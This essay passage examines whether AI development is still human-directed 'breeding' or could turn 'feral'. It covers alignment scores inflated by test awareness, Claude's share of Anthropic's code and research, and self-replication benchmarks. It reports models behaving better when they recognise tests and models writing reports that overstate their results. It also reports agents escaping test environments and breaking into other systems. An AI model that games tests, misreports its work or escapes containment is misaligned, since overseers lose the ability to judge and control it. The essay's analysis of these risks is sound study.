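The scores may also exaggerate the improvement. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed Petri as the first measure of alignment that developers could work to improve. But once developers optimise for a measure, a better score can partly reflect a closer fit to the test instead of better behaviour. A reader commenting on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* adds that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of ordinary situations,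 but recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate would be 2%, half that of an earlier model that behaved the same in use but recognised none of its tests.

Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable. He trusts a process of trial and correction, in which each mistake makes the next easier to fix. The April 2025 update is a good example of this process working, but the process depends on people noticing the mistakes and being able to survive them.

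Not everyone in the AI industry trusts competition to deliver safety. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported slowing down, while President Trump and other technology leaders have opposed it. Company heads might support a slowdown because established companies gain from rules that hold back newcomers. That motive is less plausible for the employees, many of whom would probably lose money if their own companies slowed down.

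### Who designs the next generation

Breeders have more control than the animals they breed partly because the animals don't help to design their offspring, but AI systems now help to design their successors. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) and other reports based on the company's filings for its stock market launch. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

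Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because a hundred can be worth more than ten thousand. The share of research that Claude leads is more useful. Anthropic defines leading as being able to do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* that this share rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to 26% in August. About 90% of research and development involved what the company calls collaboration, in which Claude does large pieces of work under close human direction. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at the time. If one person spent a minute checking each agent, one round would take 500 hours, so most of the supervision has to be automatic.

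People still seem to decide what the work is for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who set a goal and no longer need to specify a method, while Claude remains much weaker at judging which goals are worth pursuing. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, although each spent thousands of dollars on experiments. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method.

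The overstated reports may be the more worrying result. People who make the final decision about which model to release can still lose much of their control if they have to rely on AI systems' accounts of how well each candidate works. In Harris's model, a similar arrangement favoured systems that misled their judges.

Outsiders can't easily check how close Anthropic is to this point. The company has said it is near its threshold for drastically faster progress, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusually wide access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is another drawback of competition,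 since the information that would help the public judge the danger is also useful to rivals.

### Whether anything has gone feral

Selection among AI systems would be feral only if the systems copied themselves without a person deciding that they should, passed on differences that affected how fast they spread, and continued for enough rounds that those that spread faster displaced the others. A system that escaped and copied itself once would be dangerous, but it wouldn't yet be evolving.

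AI systems can already do much of what they would need to do to copy themselves. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the separate skills involved. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, or in 9 of 20 when the institute used the hardest version of each. By the end of that year, the institute reported success rates above 60% for two leading models, though it thought an attempt to spread in the real world was unlikely to succeed. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results probably understate what the best systems can do now.

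In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. These incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of what an agent does. They would be evidence of feral selection only if the agents had also left copies of themselves that varied and kept spreading, and neither company has reported that.

Selection among AI systems now in use is still breeding, because people do the selecting. Inside companies, models vary and later versions inherit traits from earlier ones over repeated rounds, but people decide which versions to train, release and retire. No single company controls the spread of open models, but somebody has to choose to download and run each copy.

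Spiral Personas are perhaps the closest to a feral case. Nobody planned them, the texts varied as people and chatbots rewrote them, and some users passed them on without understanding what they were spreading. But each text needed a person to paste it somewhere or a company to run the model that read it, and the copying slowed when people lost interest. If AI agents posted a later version, found new models to read it and paid for its computing time, its spread would no longer depend on people's interest.
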